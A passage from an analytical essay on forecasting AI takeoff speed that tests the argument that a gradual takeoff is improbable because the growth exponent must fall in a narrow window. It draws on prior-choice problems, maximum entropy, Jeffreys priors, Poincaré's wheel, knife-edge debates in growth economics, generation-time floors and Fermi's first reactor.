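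The meaning of the parameters limits q on one side. If λ is at most 1, as it is usually read, and β is at least 0, meaning that improvements never get easier to find, then q is at most 2. A takeoff of 20 doublings that starts at one doubling a month would then last at least two months. This limit is less firm than the Planck scale, because the average estimate of λ from Chan and colleagues is above 1. β has no upper limit, so q can still be any negative number, and a flat distribution over all values of q below 2 makes a fizzle certain. r also has no upper limit, because β can be arbitrarily close to zero.

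The history of AI research gives tighter limits on r. With Davidson and Houlden's recent doubling time of three months, an r of 0.01 would mean that cumulative research effort had doubled a hundred times every three months. An r of 100 would mean that it had doubled only once in 25 years, far more slowly than it actually has.

However, these limits come from data. Barnes discusses a similar limit on the strength of gravity, G. In the Cavendish experiment, physicists measure G by hanging small masses from a wire and watching larger masses attract them. Strong enough gravity would crush the apparatus, so its survival puts an upper limit on G. Barnes calls using this limit almost "cheating", because it puts data into a prior that is supposed to come before the data. A forecaster has no reason to avoid doing this, but the record that rules out r = 100 is also evidence about which of the remaining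 values are likely. A forecaster who spreads probability evenly between the limits ignores that evidence.

### Learning from data with an improper prior

Barnes notes that an improper prior can be harmless for estimating a parameter from data. If the prior is flat near the values that fit the data, its height cancels out of the calculation. Suppose a study measures r as 1.2, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.4. Starting with a flat distribution over all positive values of r then gives a bell curve centred on 1.2. The takeoff window has a probability of 46%, and the window from 0.01 to 100 has a probability of more than 99%. The coarse-tuning problem no longer arises, and ending the original range at 100 would hardly change these probabilities.

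A flat distribution over β, by contrast, stays improper after the study. If r were almost zero, the study would still measure 1.2 about 1% as often as it would if r were 1.2. Since r = 1/β, values of r near zero correspond to an infinite range of β, and 1% of an infinite total is still infinite. A fizzle therefore remains certain, even though the measurement is above the threshold.

Updating on data can therefore turn some improper priors, but not all, into proper posterior distributions. The narrow-window argument has no data to update on, since its conclusion is supposed to follow from the size of the window.

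### Distributions that are not flat

The principle of indifference applies most naturally to a finite list of possibilities. Many distributions over an infinite range do have a total probability of 1. Barnes thinks physicists have reason to favour values near 1 for constants without units. Numbers in physical formulas are often products of a few simple factors such as 2 and π, and each factor is about as likely to multiply the result as to divide it, so very large and very small results are rare.

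The same reasoning, applied to r, gives a distribution over ln r that peaks at the threshold. If the distribution is a bell curve with about two-thirds of its probability within a factor of two of r = 1, r has a 27% chance of falling in the takeoff window. If two-thirds of the probability lies within a factor of ten, the chance is 8%. Hossenfelder's complaint about physics applies here too, because someone has to choose the width of the curve. No one has shown that r is a product of such factors, either.

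Díaz-Pachón and colleagues want a rule that depends less on personal judgment, so they use maximum entropy, another of Jaynes's ideas. Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution leaves us about a value, and they choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what is known. If only a finite range is known, that distribution is flat. For a positive number with a known average, the distribution is exponential, with a density that is highest at zero and falls by the same percentage with every equal step. For a number that can be positive or negative and has a known average and variance, the distribution is a bell curve.

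A constant's average over all possible universes is unknown, so Díaz-Pachón and colleagues choose the average that makes its life-permitting range most probable, which gives an upper bound on the range's probability. With an exponential distribution, the bound is about 0.74ε for a small range that extends a fraction ε on either side of its midpoint. They cite an estimate that gravity's strength relative to the expansion of the universe has to be right to within 10^−60, so its bound is tiny. For the size of the density variations in the early universe, they use a range from 10^−6 to 10^−5, which gives a bound of about 70%, so they call this tuning coarse.

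If r has an exponential distribution, the probability of the takeoff window is at most 18%, while that of the wide window can be as high as 99.9%. The bound for the takeoff window is also 18% if β has an exponential distribution, because it depends only on the ratio between the window's ends. But the probability of an explosion is 39% under the distribution over r that reaches this bound, and 64% under the one over β.

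Díaz-Pachón and colleagues also treat some constants as ratios of two quantities, each with its own exponential distribution. Their method applies directly to r, which is the ratio of λ to β, and gives a probability of at most 12% that r lies between 0.82 and 1.33. A stricter definition of gradual takeoff would lower these bounds. For example, if gradual takeoff requires 53 doublings that each take at least a week, q must lie between 0.96 and 1.04, and an exponential distribution over β gives that range a probability of at most 3%.

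Whether these bounds support the narrow-window argument depends on the family of distributions. An exponential distribution can't concentrate its probability around r = 1, because its density is always highest at zero. A bell curve over ln r can, and as we narrow it around r = 1, the takeoff window's probability approaches 100%. Díaz-Pachón and colleagues find the same problem when they let the ratio involving gravity be negative as well as positive. They then get a small bound by requiring the curve to be centred at zero, which lies outside their life-permitting range. The same requirement doesn't give a small bound for ln r, because ln r = 0 is the threshold and lies inside the takeoff window.

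### Complete neutrality

Norton (2010), in *Cosmic Confusions*, argues that probabilities can't represent complete ignorance. He compares two theories on which other universes have different values of Planck's constant. In one, a known random process spreads the values over a wide range, so any small interval is improbable. In the other, we know nothing about the values, so the evidence neither favours nor counts against a small interval. If we express this neutrality as a low probability for the interval, we have to give the remaining values a high probability, although nothing supports them.

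Norton proposes that under complete neutrality, all claims that the evidence leaves open have the same degree of support. One of his reasons is that neutrality should not depend on how we describe the possibilities. Suppose our ignorance about r gives equal support to the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2. If we are just as ignorant about the square root of r, those two intervals have equal support for the square root too, so r has equal support for being between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 4. The intervals from 1 to 2 and from 1 to 4 then have the same support, although the second contains the first. Further changes of variable extend this result to all intervals, including infinite ones. These degrees of support can't be probabilities, because the support for an interval isn't the sum of the support for its parts.

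On this account, people who make the narrow-window argument treat a lack of support for the takeoff window as evidence against it. Under complete neutrality, the claims that r lies inside the window, outside it, and between 0.01 and 100 all have equal support. Fine and coarse windows are again supported equally, but neither is improbable.

Norton also warns against choosing an arbitrary prior and hoping that evidence will correct it. In his example, a cosmic parameter has infinitely many possible values, and someone who knows nothing about them happens to assign a probability of 0.00095 to one and 0.00005 to another. Evidence then rules out every value except these two. The first now has a probability of 95% and the second 5%, entirely because of the original guess.

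Fumagalli replies that a theory may favour some values of a parameter without determining the actual one, in which case the evidence is not completely neutral. This reply is more persuasive for takeoff than for physics, because people have measured the returns to research in AI and other fields. Norton's account fits arguments that use no such evidence, such as Yudkowsky's keyhole argument, but it doesn't describe everything we know about r.

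### Sets of priors

A less drastic approach is to use a set of probability distributions and report the highest and lowest probability they give. Fumagalli mentions such imprecise probabilities as one answer to the charge that any single distribution is arbitrary. Norton rejects them because they use additive probabilities to imitate a kind of support that isn't additive. But for someone planning for takeoff, a range of probabilities may be more useful than a statement that all possibilities have equal support.

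If the set contains every flat distribution over r or over β that starts at zero and ends anywhere from 2 to 1,000, the probability of the takeoff window lies between 0.05% and 26%, and the probability of an explosion lies between 0.1% and 99.9%. This set supports a weak version of the narrow-window argument, that a gradual takeoff has at most about one chance in four. It leaves almost entirely open whether a fizzle or an explosion is more likely.

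The upper figure is 26% only because the set excludes distributions that peak sharply near the threshold. Adding a bell curve over ln r centred at r = 1, with two-thirds of its probability within 10% of that value, would raise the figure to 98%. Whether such a curve belongs in the set depends on whether anything about research or the economy would keep r close to 1.

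## Choosing a measure, and what survives the choice

Even if a growth parameter has firm limits, a flat distribution over it depends on the choice of variable. Suppose λ is 1 and r lies between 0.5 and 2. Then β, which equals 1/r, also lies between 0.5 and 2. The table compares three flat distributions over this range. The takeoff window is again the range in which 20 doublings, starting at one a month, take between six months and ten years in total.

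| Flat in | Growth accelerates (r above 1) | Takeoff window (r from 0.82 to 1.33) |
|---|---|---|
| β | 33% | 31% |
| ln r | 50% | 35% |
| r | 67% | 34% |

The choice of variable can double the probability of acceleration, but it hardly changes the probability of the window. This is because the three densities are almost equal near r = 1 and differ mostly towards the ends of the range.

### The cube factory

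The philosopher Bas van Fraassen devised a well-known example of this problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives a simple version. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If all lengths are equally likely, the probability that the next cube has a side of half a foot or less is 1/2. But such a cube has faces of at most a quarter of a square foot, so if all areas up to one square foot are equally likely, the probability is 1/4. If all volumes are equally likely, it is 1/8. A flat distribution over the kth power of the length gives 2^(−k), so anyone who can choose k freely can get any probability between 0 and 1.

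In *Simplicity and indifference*, Schwarz says the tricky part of the principle of indifference is explaining which possibilities are similar enough to get equal probability. This is also a problem for short lists of possibilities. *Review of Myrvold Beyond Chance and Credence* gives the example of a book of unknown colour, whose probability of being red is 1/2 if the options are "red" and "not red", but 1/3 if they are red, blue and green. Likewise, a gradual takeoff gets 1/2 if the options are "gradual" and "not gradual", but 1/3 if they are a fizzle, a gradual takeoff and an explosion.

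In *Science and Hypothesis*, the mathematician Henri Poincaré discusses the chance of throwing at least one six with two dice. If we distinguish the dice, there are 36 possible throws, and 11 of them (31%) include a six. If we don't, there are 21 combinations, and 6 of them (29%) include a six. Real dice follow the first count, but photons follow the second kind, in which swapping two particles doesn't create a new case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody could have known which particles follow which count without evidence from physics.

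### Symmetry and log-uniform priors

Jaynes tried to save the principle of indifference with the rule that Evrard and Coles applied to the universe, that we should assign the same probabilities in two problems if we know the same things in both. If someone learns the sides of the cubes as numbers but doesn't know whether the unit is an inch or a foot, changing the unit shouldn't change the probabilities they assign. Ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio should therefore be equally probable.

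The result is a log-uniform prior, which solves the cube problem if the range has a lower limit. If the sides lie between an eighth of a foot and one foot, the range covers three doublings, and two of them lie below half a foot. The probability that a side is shorter than half a foot is therefore 2/3, and it stays 2/3 if we describe the cubes by area or volume, because taking a power only multiplies the logarithm by a constant.

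Many statisticians use log-uniform priors for positive quantities whose order of magnitude is unknown. Such a prior on r has the advantage of giving the same result for 1/r. But Jaynes's reason for using it doesn't apply, because r is a pure number and changing units doesn't change its value. Symmetry between r and 1/r would also require us to know the same things about λ as about β, but λ is usually at most 1, while β has no upper limit.

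The even odds of acceleration also depend on the model having only one returns parameter. Tadepalli's model has one for the efficiency of AI and another for its capability, and progress keeps accelerating only if both are above 1. If the two are independent and each has even odds of being above 1, the probability of an explosion falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

Jaynes's reasoning works better for the duration of a takeoff, which we can measure in days or years. It therefore gives some support to the logarithmic scale in Yudkowsky's keyhole argument. But it assumes we know nothing that would suggest a particular length of time, and we do know, for example, that AI software has recently doubled in efficiency about every three months.

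### Maximum entropy

To apply the principle of maximum entropy to a list of outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, we maximise the entropy

−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 0.69, while a split of 90% to 10% has an entropy of 0.33. If we know only which outcomes are possible, we therefore treat them as equally likely under the principle of maximum entropy.

For a continuous quantity, replacing the sum with an integral makes the entropy depend on which variable we use. Over the range in the first table, maximising it gives a flat distribution over β if we use β, or over r if we use r. Jaynes corrected this by defining entropy relative to a reference measure. The result then no longer depends on the variable, but if we know only the range, the distribution that maximises entropy is proportional to the reference measure, so the principle doesn't tell us which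 measure to start with.

On an infinite range, the principle also needs a constraint such as a known average, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no general theory determines which constraint to use. Díaz-Pachón and colleagues centre their bell curve at zero to favour neither sign. If we centre the curve for q at zero, the takeoff window from 0.78 to 1.25 has a probability of at most 11%, however wide the curve is. If we centre q − 1 at zero instead, the middle of the curve is at the threshold, and the window's probability can be anything up to 100%. Both quantities can be positive or negative, but q − 1 seems the better choice because its sign determines whether growth accelerates.

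### Jeffreys priors

Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist and statistician, proposed a rule that gives the same distribution whichever variable we start with. It uses the Fisher information, I, which measures how sharply an experiment could distinguish a value of the parameter from nearby values. The density is proportional to its square root:

p(q) ∝ √I(q)

Suppose a measurement would give m(q) on average, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation s. If s is the same for every q, √I is |m′(q)|/s, where m′ is the rate at which the average result changes with q.

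For takeoff, the measurement could be of a doubling time. Each doubling takes 2^(1−q) times as long as the last, so if the first takes a time D, the doubling k places later takes D_k, where

ln D_k = ln D + k·(1 − q)·ln 2

If D is known and the noise in ln D_k is constant, √I is k·ln 2/s. This doesn't depend on q, so the Jeffreys prior is flat in q. Measuring several doublings raises the information by the same amount for every q, so the prior stays flat.

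To convert this into a density for r, let λ be fixed. Then q = 1 + λ − λ/r, and a small change in r changes q by λ/r² times as much. The density for r is therefore

p(r) ∝ 1/r²

A flat distribution over q has a density over r that is four times as high at r = 0.5 as at r = 1, and a quarter as high at r = 2. When λ = 1, q equals 2 − β, so between r = 0.5 and r = 2 this distribution gives the same 33% chance of acceleration as a flat distribution over β.

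Constant logarithmic noise means that errors are typically the same percentage of a doubling time, whether it is a week or a year. This is plausible if improvements arrive at random moments. If each improvement doubles A, the wait for the next one has an exponential distribution, and its spread on a logarithmic scale doesn't depend on its average. But if errors are typically the same number of days, we can determine q more precisely when doublings are long. If we measure the second doubling, the Jeffreys density then halves each time q increases by 1.

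A different experiment can also change the prior. Suppose researchers plot the logarithm of software efficiency against the logarithm of cumulative research effort. The slope is r, and if the points scatter by a constant amount around the line, the Jeffreys prior is flat in r. The chance of acceleration in the first table is then 67%. So the prior depends on how someone would measure the parameter, even though it doesn't depend on the choice of variable, and that is an odd property for a belief about AI research.

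Fixing λ matters too, because doubling times determine only the difference between λ and β. If q is 1.1, r is 1.11 when λ is 1 and 1.25 when λ is 0.5.

### Units of capability

Squaring A halves the distance between q and 1. More generally, suppose someone records B = A^c, where c is a positive number. Then

dB/dt = c·A^(c−1)·dA/dt = c·g·B^(1+(q−1)/c)

The new growth exponent, q′, satisfies q′ − 1 = (q − 1)/c. The takeoff window of 0.78 to 1.25 shrinks to 0.978 to 1.025 if c is 10, and expands to −1.2 to 3.5 if c is 0.1. The takeoff is the same in each case, but its 20 doublings of A count as 200 doublings if c is 10 and as two if c is 0.1. The width of a range in q is therefore meaningful only once the scale of A is fixed.

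Someone who relabels A must also convert their probability distribution. With c = 10, a flat distribution over q from 0 to 2 becomes a flat distribution over q′ from 0.9 to 1.1, and the window's probability is still 23.5%. A second modeller who uses B might mistakenly choose the range from 0 to 2 for q′ because it looks equally reasonable. The window's probability would then fall to 2.35%, even though both modellers have the same evidence about AI.

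The threshold stays at 1 for every c, and r doesn't change either. Choosing c = β makes the growth exponent equal r, because q − 1 = β·(r − 1). Tadepalli shows that A^β grows with cumulative research, after allowing for duplicated work. In Davidson and Houlden's example, where q was 1.18 and r was 2.5, the exponent becomes 2.5 with this choice.

A definition can also fix the scale. For example, if A is defined as the number of copies of an AI that a given stock of hardware can run, A² can't be used in its place, and q − 1 equals λ − β. Intelligence has no comparable unit to fix its scale.

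Applying Jaynes's symmetry rule to this lack of units gives the same measure as in the comparison with cosmology, proportional to 1/|q − 1|. Its total is infinite, so to get probabilities we can limit q to the range from 0 to 2 and exclude values within 0.001 of the threshold. The takeoff window then contains 78% of the probability below the threshold and 80% of the probability above it. If we exclude only values within a millionth of the threshold, these figures rise to 89% and 90%. A rule meant to express ignorance can therefore make a gradual takeoff likely, although how likely depends on the cutoff.

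Relabelling never moves a value of q across the threshold, so the symmetry can't determine how to divide probability between the two sides. Either side could have 99% of it. The symmetry also can't determine a distribution over r, because relabelling leaves r unchanged.

### Logarithmic and bounded scales

Taking a logarithm, as in Ord's example of Elo ratings in chess, is a more drastic change than taking a power. If B = ln A, the growth equation becomes

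dB/dt = g·e^((q−1)·B)

At q = 1, B grows at a constant speed. At any other value of q, B's speed is not a power of B, so B has no growth exponent. When A's speed is proportional to A·log(A), A grows doubly exponentially and B grows exponentially. The same progress can have increasing returns on one scale and diminishing returns on the other.

Singular growth is still singular when measured on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm of a quantity reaches infinity exactly when the quantity does. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without bound whenever the other does. If growth is singular on one of two similar measures, it is singular on the other at the same date.

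Some natural measures are not similar, and one can become infinite while another stays finite. In one of Ord's examples, the average time an AI works before making a mistake becomes infinite on some date, while its percentage of correct answers only reaches 100%. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where the original equations contained an infinity that physicists later removed by changing coordinates. He also warns against misreading the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. The time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the AI has a 50% chance of completing. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, but the AI might still lack other abilities.

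Whether growth is singular depends on the whole curve, including levels of A that no AI has reached. Ord therefore concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm singular growth nor rule it out without strong assumptions about the growth law.

A more practical quantity that relabelling doesn't change is the time between two particular AI systems. If a takeoff begins with one and ends with the other, both dates stay the same whatever scale we choose. Whether the takeoff lasts between six months and ten years is therefore a factual question that doesn't depend on the scale. We can convert that range of durations into an interval of q only after we choose a growth law and a scale.

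### An upper bound without a preferred measure

An exact value such as q = 1 has probability zero under any density, and relabelling the parameter doesn't change that. Poincaré's *Calcul des probabilités* (1912) gives a similar example, in which a number drawn from any continuous density is irrational with probability 1. But having probability zero doesn't make the threshold q = 1 special, because q = 1.39 and q = 2 also have probability zero.

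For a window with some width, we can calculate an upper bound.

1. The density of q is at most c everywhere in the takeoff window.
2. The window has width w.
3. The probability of a gradual takeoff is therefore at most c·w.

This is the sound core of the narrow-window argument. It doesn't require a flat distribution, limits on q or a preferred variable. If we relabel A so that the window becomes ten times narrower, the density becomes ten times higher, so the bound stays the same.

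The table applies the bound to three windows from earlier sections, all with a first doubling of one month. A maximum density of 1 means, for example, that no interval of length 0.1 has a probability above 10%. The last column shows the standard deviation at which a bell curve centred on the window would give it a probability of 50%.

| Takeoff | Window in q | Largest probability if the density is at most 1 | Standard deviation for a 50% chance |
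|---|---|---|---|
| 20 doublings | 0.78 to 1.25 | 47% | 0.35 |
| 53 doublings, each at least a week | 0.96 to 1.04 | 8% | 0.06 |
| 200 doublings, each at least a week | 1.008 to 1.011 | 0.3% | 0.002 |

For 20 doublings, the bound is too weak to show that a gradual takeoff is improbable. It is much stronger for 200 doublings, where assigning a 50% probability to q being in the window would require either very precise knowledge of q or a cause that keeps q within that narrow range.

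The argument still needs its first premise, because we can calculate w from a definition of gradual takeoff but can't calculate c from w. Wells's defence of naturalness supports a low c for an extremely small window, but it doesn't rule out a density of 1 or 2, which is enough to make the widest window likely.

Díaz-Pachón and colleagues suggest limiting how much information a prior contains, which for a bell curve means limiting the ratio of its average to its standard deviation. This in effect limits the curve's height near the window, which gives a bound of the same kind. If q's average is at most three times its standard deviation, the window from 0.96 to 1.04 has a probability of at most about 10%. But if somebody had measured q as 1.00 with a standard error of 0.05, the ratio would be 20 and the window's probability would be 58%. Anyone who applies the limit is therefore assuming that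 nobody has such good evidence.

If density is fairly even across a window, cutting the window in half cuts its probability roughly in half, even if we don't know how high the density is. But the upper bound on its probability doesn't determine how to divide the rest. If a gradual takeoff has a probability of at most 8%, the other 92% or more could belong mostly to fizzles or mostly to explosions.

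### Poincaré's wheel

Sometimes we can work out how probability is divided without choosing a particular prior. Poincaré considers a wheel with many equal sections, alternately red and black. Someone spins it hard, and a fixed pointer shows which colour it stops at. The result depends on the total angle the wheel turns through. Nobody knows the probability density of that angle, but the probability of red is still very close to 1/2.

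His proof divides the possible angles into strips of width ε, the width of one section, so that every other strip leads to red. Let A here be the largest possible angle, and suppose the slope of the density is never steeper than M.

1. Across two neighbouring strips, the density changes by at most 2Mε.
2. The probabilities of the red strip and the black one therefore differ by at most 2Mε².
3. There are A/(2ε) such pairs.
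4. The total probabilities of red and black therefore differ by at most M·A·ε.

Suppose a wheel with 36 sections can turn up to 20 times, and the density rises steadily until 10 turns and then falls steadily to zero. Measured in turns, M is 0.01 and ε is 1/36, so the probabilities of red and black differ by at most 0.0056. The probability of red is therefore between 49.7% and 50.3%, and adding more sections would bring it closer to 50%.

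This method of arbitrary functions also avoids the cube problem. A flat distribution over the wheel's initial speed, its square or its cube gives almost the same probability of red, because a smooth change of variable stretches neighbouring strips by nearly the same amount. But Poincaré stresses that we could calculate nothing if we knew nothing about the density, and his proof requires a limit on the density's slope.

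Strevens names the two conditions in *Probability Out Of Determinism*. The wheel is "microconstant", meaning that red results from the same share of speeds within every small range. This share, the "strike ratio", would be one-third if a third of the sections were red. The density must also be "macroperiodic", or nearly flat over small ranges. A density concentrated on the speeds that lead to red would violate this and raise the probability of red above its strike ratio. Faster spins make the strips narrower and so allow more uneven densities. However, Strevens objects to relying on the limit of infinite speed, because a real croupier can't spin the wheel arbitrarily fast.

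Philosophers disagree about what kind of probability results. Myrvold (2010), in *Deterministic Laws and Epistemic Chances*, builds on Poincaré's method to define a kind of chance that can exist even if the laws of physics are deterministic. On his account, people may start with different beliefs about the wheel's speed, but if those beliefs are reasonable, the wheel's motion leads them all to a probability of about 1/2 for red. De Canson (2022), in *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions*, replies that the motion is not essential. Her counterexample is an urn with six numbered balls, three blue and three white. Someone's probabilities for the numbers determine what their probabilities for the colours should be, though nothing in the urn moves. In her view, the wheel example works because we go from a detailed description to a coarser one.

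### Why one threshold is not enough

If de Canson is right, how the outcomes are arranged over the possible values of q is what matters for takeoff. On the wheel, red and black alternate with each slight increase in spin speed. In the growth equation, growth slows at every q below 1 and accelerates at every q above 1, so a smooth density can put nearly all of its probability in either region.

For example, three bell curves for q with a standard deviation of 0.3 and averages of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 are equally smooth, but they give accelerating growth a probability of 25%, 50% and 75% respectively. If slowing and accelerating growth instead alternated in strips of width 0.05, all three curves would give accelerating growth a probability of 50%, to dozens of decimal places.

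Poincaré's formula leads to the same conclusion. For q between 0 and 2, each strip is 1 wide, so the probabilities of slowing and accelerating growth differ by at most 2M. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so this limit is informative only if M is below 0.5. To show that the odds are nearly even, we would have to assume that the density is nearly flat over the whole range.

Sensitivity to small differences removes the influence of the prior only if the outcomes alternate, as they do on the wheel. Growth is very sensitive to small differences near the threshold, as Ord emphasises, but a higher q always means a shorter takeoff. The probability that a takeoff lasts less than six months is therefore the probability that q lies above the upper end of the window, which still depends on the prior.

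The outcomes do alternate as q increases if we ask which weekday the takeoff will end on. With 20 doublings at one a month, an increase of about 0.0017 in q near the threshold brings the end forward by a week. Any density that is smooth at that scale gives each weekday a probability of about 1/7. We can therefore estimate the weekday probabilities without knowing much about q, but we need to know more about q to predict whether there will be an explosion.

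A second parameter doesn't help unless it creates a finely alternating pattern. In Tadepalli's model, explosions fill a single undivided corner of the space.

Strevens's own account of probability is also hard to apply to AI takeoff. He avoids assuming a distribution of initial speeds by relying on how often different speeds actually occur in long series of spins, but we have no long series of takeoffs.

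Poincaré gives a reason for ruling out densities that favour the red strips. He notes that the asteroids should now be spread almost evenly around the Sun, unless they started on a tightly wound spiral chosen to line them all up today. He rejects such a start because there is no sufficient reason for an unknown cause to have followed such a complicated pattern. We can't dismiss a high density near the growth threshold in the same way, because it needs only one peak, and a single cause that keeps λ close to β could produce it.

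## Mechanisms that would make values near the threshold likely

A thermostat keeps a room within about a degree of 20°C for most of the winter, although that band is a tiny part of the possible range. If something similar keeps AI research near the growth threshold, the probability density of q is high there, so even a narrow takeoff window can be likely.

Phil Goetz raised this possibility in his 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky. He found the keyhole argument convincing only if the whole process contains no negative feedback, meaning a response that slows growth when it speeds up. Yudkowsky gave the example of governments and bureaucracies, which expand in good times and then hinder further growth. He expected AI to lack such feedback because it comes from human stupidity and conflicting incentives, and he asked why an AI wouldn't crush any that remained.

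A mechanism could make a gradual takeoff more likely by holding q near 1, by widening the range of exponents that produce a gradual takeoff, or by replacing the growth equation with one that has no threshold at q = 1. All three would weaken the narrow-window argument, but only the first would make values near the threshold more likely.

### The knife-edge dispute in growth economics

Growth economists have long faced a similar problem. Income per person has grown at a remarkably stable rate in most rich countries for many decades, and early models of research-driven growth could reproduce this only with an exponent of exactly the right value. In Paul Romer's model of 1990, the research equation has λ = 1 and β = 0:

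dA/dt = δ·L·A

With a fixed number of researchers, technology grows exponentially if β is 0. If β is slightly above 0, growth gradually slows, and if β is slightly below 0, growth accelerates so quickly that technology would become infinite in finite time.

Charles Jones objected in 1995 that β = 0 is an arbitrary choice and conflicts with the data. In Romer's model, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, but the number of researchers had risen for decades without a matching rise in growth. Jones thought the most natural value was β = 1, where existing ideas make new ones neither easier nor harder to find.

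In Jones's own model, β can be any positive number, and population growth drives technology. If research labour grows at a steady rate n, the growth rate of A settles at r times n. When A grows faster than this, problems get harder more quickly than the workforce expands, so growth slows. When A grows more slowly, the extra researchers speed it up. With labour growing at 3% a year, technology growth settles at 1% a year if r is 1/3 and at 1.5% if r is 1/2. This is negative feedback of the kind Goetz had in mind, and it works without fine-tuning r.

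Jones's model still contains an exponent of exactly 1, on L in its population equation, dL/dt = n·L. Growiec (2010), in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, argues that any model whose solution follows a fixed pattern, exponential or otherwise, needs at least one such knife-edge condition, and that a tiny change in some parameter can overturn the model's long-run predictions.

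But some of these conditions are easier to justify than others. Twice as many people have roughly twice as many children, which is a reason to expect an exponent of 1 for population. In 1988, Robert Lucas also chose an exponent of 1 for the growth of human skills, but he recommended it because it produces sustained growth, which is the result it was meant to explain.

Economists disagree about how serious the problem is. Jones treated Romer's condition as a defect. Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) agree that Romer's model and its relatives rest on a knife-edge assumption, but argue that the underlying theory is more general than it appears. Horii (2023), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, treats the condition as a puzzle because growth has been stable, yet studies of firms and industries have not confirmed the exact exponent. He therefore looks for a theory that doesn't assume exponential growth.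 Economists can't dismiss stable growth as improbable, since it has already happened, so the knife-edge condition gives them a reason to look for a better explanation.

Jones's mechanism would not survive full automation on fixed hardware, because the research workforce would then grow with A instead of with the population. Growth in computing power could partly replace it. If computing power grows at a rate c and r is below 1, the growth rate of A settles at

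g_A = r·c/(1 − r)

If computing power doubles every year, A would eventually double once a year if r is 0.5 and four times a year if r is 0.8. With λ = 1 and a takeoff of 20 doublings that starts at about one doubling a month, the takeoff window runs from q = 0.33 to q = 1.20, compared with 0.78 to 1.25 on fixed hardware. Growing computing power therefore widens the window a lot, mostly by including takeoffs that would otherwise be too slow, but it doesn't make values near q = 1 more likely.

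Hardware also provides a structural reason to expect an exponent near 1. Trammell points out that doubling all the labour, machines and materials used to make ordinary goods at least doubles output, because people can do the same things twice. If the owners of a fleet of AI systems spend a fixed share of its earnings on more chips, a fleet twice as large earns twice as much and pays for twice as many chips, so the fleet grows exponentially. This would explain an exponent near 1, much as a symmetry in physics can explain why a parameter is small. The reasoning fails if a larger fleet drives down the price of its own services or runs short of electricity.

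Replication does not have this effect in software research. Two teams that make the same discovery add only one discovery, so λ need not equal β.

People who expect an explosion can also reply that AI would improve chips as well as pay for more of them, which would push the hardware exponent above 1. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates about a 50% chance that the software feedback loop would sustain accelerating progress by itself, about 65% for a loop in which AI improves chip technology, and about 80% for one in which AI increases chip production. If these estimates are right, replication sets a lower limit on the hardware exponent but does little to keep it near 1.

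### A floor on generation time

The growth equation treats self-improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He compares the process to a microphone picking up sound from its own speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume steps up about every tenth of a second, because sound takes that long to travel between them.

In AI research, a round can take seconds if an AI redesigns the software tools around a model, months if it improves the main stage of training, and decades if it helps develop a successor to today's chipmaking machines. Ord expects the quickest loops to run out of improvements early because they change only a small part of the system, so he thinks generation time probably has a floor. Trammell's point that some steps have to follow others is another reason to expect one. More chips allow more experiments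 at once, but shortening each experiment takes better technology, such as faster chips.

Suppose each round multiplies A by a fixed factor m, and the rounds get shorter until they reach a floor T*. From then on, the growth rate of A is

g_A = ln m / T*

which is constant. Ord describes a takeoff that begins with exponential growth at human speed, accelerates as AI takes over the research, and then settles into much faster exponential growth before levelling off.

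The table shows how long 20 rounds take if each round doubles A and the first takes a month. The length of each round follows the growth equation until it reaches a floor.

| q | No floor | Floor of one day | Floor of one week | Floor of ten days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 months | 20 months | 20 months | 20 months |
| 1.25 | 6.1 months | 6.1 months | 7.5 months | 8.7 months |
| 1.5 | 3.4 months | 3.6 months | 6.3 months | 7.8 months |
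| 2 | 2.0 months | 2.4 months | 5.7 months | 7.4 months |
| 3 | 1.3 months | 1.9 months | 5.4 months | 7.2 months |

With a ten-day floor, even an infinite exponent gives a takeoff of more than seven months. The takeoff window then starts at q = 0.78 and has no upper end. Any floor longer than about eight days removes the upper end, while a one-day floor leaves the window almost unchanged.

When a takeoff with any exponent above 1 reaches the floor, its exponent also changes to exactly 1, so growth becomes exponential. The floor can therefore give a single value a substantial probability, like the magnet behind the dartboard. But exponential growth may still be very fast. If each round takes a day and doubles A, A grows a thousandfold in ten days.

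These results assume that each round increases A by the same proportion, which Ord considers plausible but not certain. If each round multiplied A by ten, six rounds would improve it a millionfold, and a takeoff with a ten-day floor could take less than three months. Gains might also grow with ability. If A starts at 1 and each round adds A² to it, A passes three million after five rounds. A floor prevents A from reaching infinity in finite time, but it doesn't by itself prevent acceleration.

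Those who expect very fast takeoffs can reply that AI would lower the floor. Ord discusses a proposal by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in which each AI system speeds up the training of the next. Eth and Davidson don't suggest that this could continue forever, so the dispute is about how low the floor is. Yudkowsky borrows the term "prompt critical" from nuclear physics for an AI that can improve itself quickly, without waiting for new chip factories.

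### The first nuclear pile

In 1942 Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built a pile of uranium and graphite bricks at the University of Chicago. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron went on to produce by splitting uranium atoms. A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1, and the number of neutrons grows exponentially if k is above 1.

Fermi had calculated that the pile would pass k = 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. As his team added the 57th, they inserted rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. On 2 December they pulled one rod out six inches at a time. After each step, the neutron level rose and then settled. Fermi then ordered another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would keep climbing. The level doubled every two minutes until they shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

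At that point k was 1.0006. The growth was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons from splitting uranium are released late, when the fragments decay. Without these delayed neutrons k would have been 0.9946, so the reaction could not grow faster than they arrived. If the other neutrons alone had made k 1.0006, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second.

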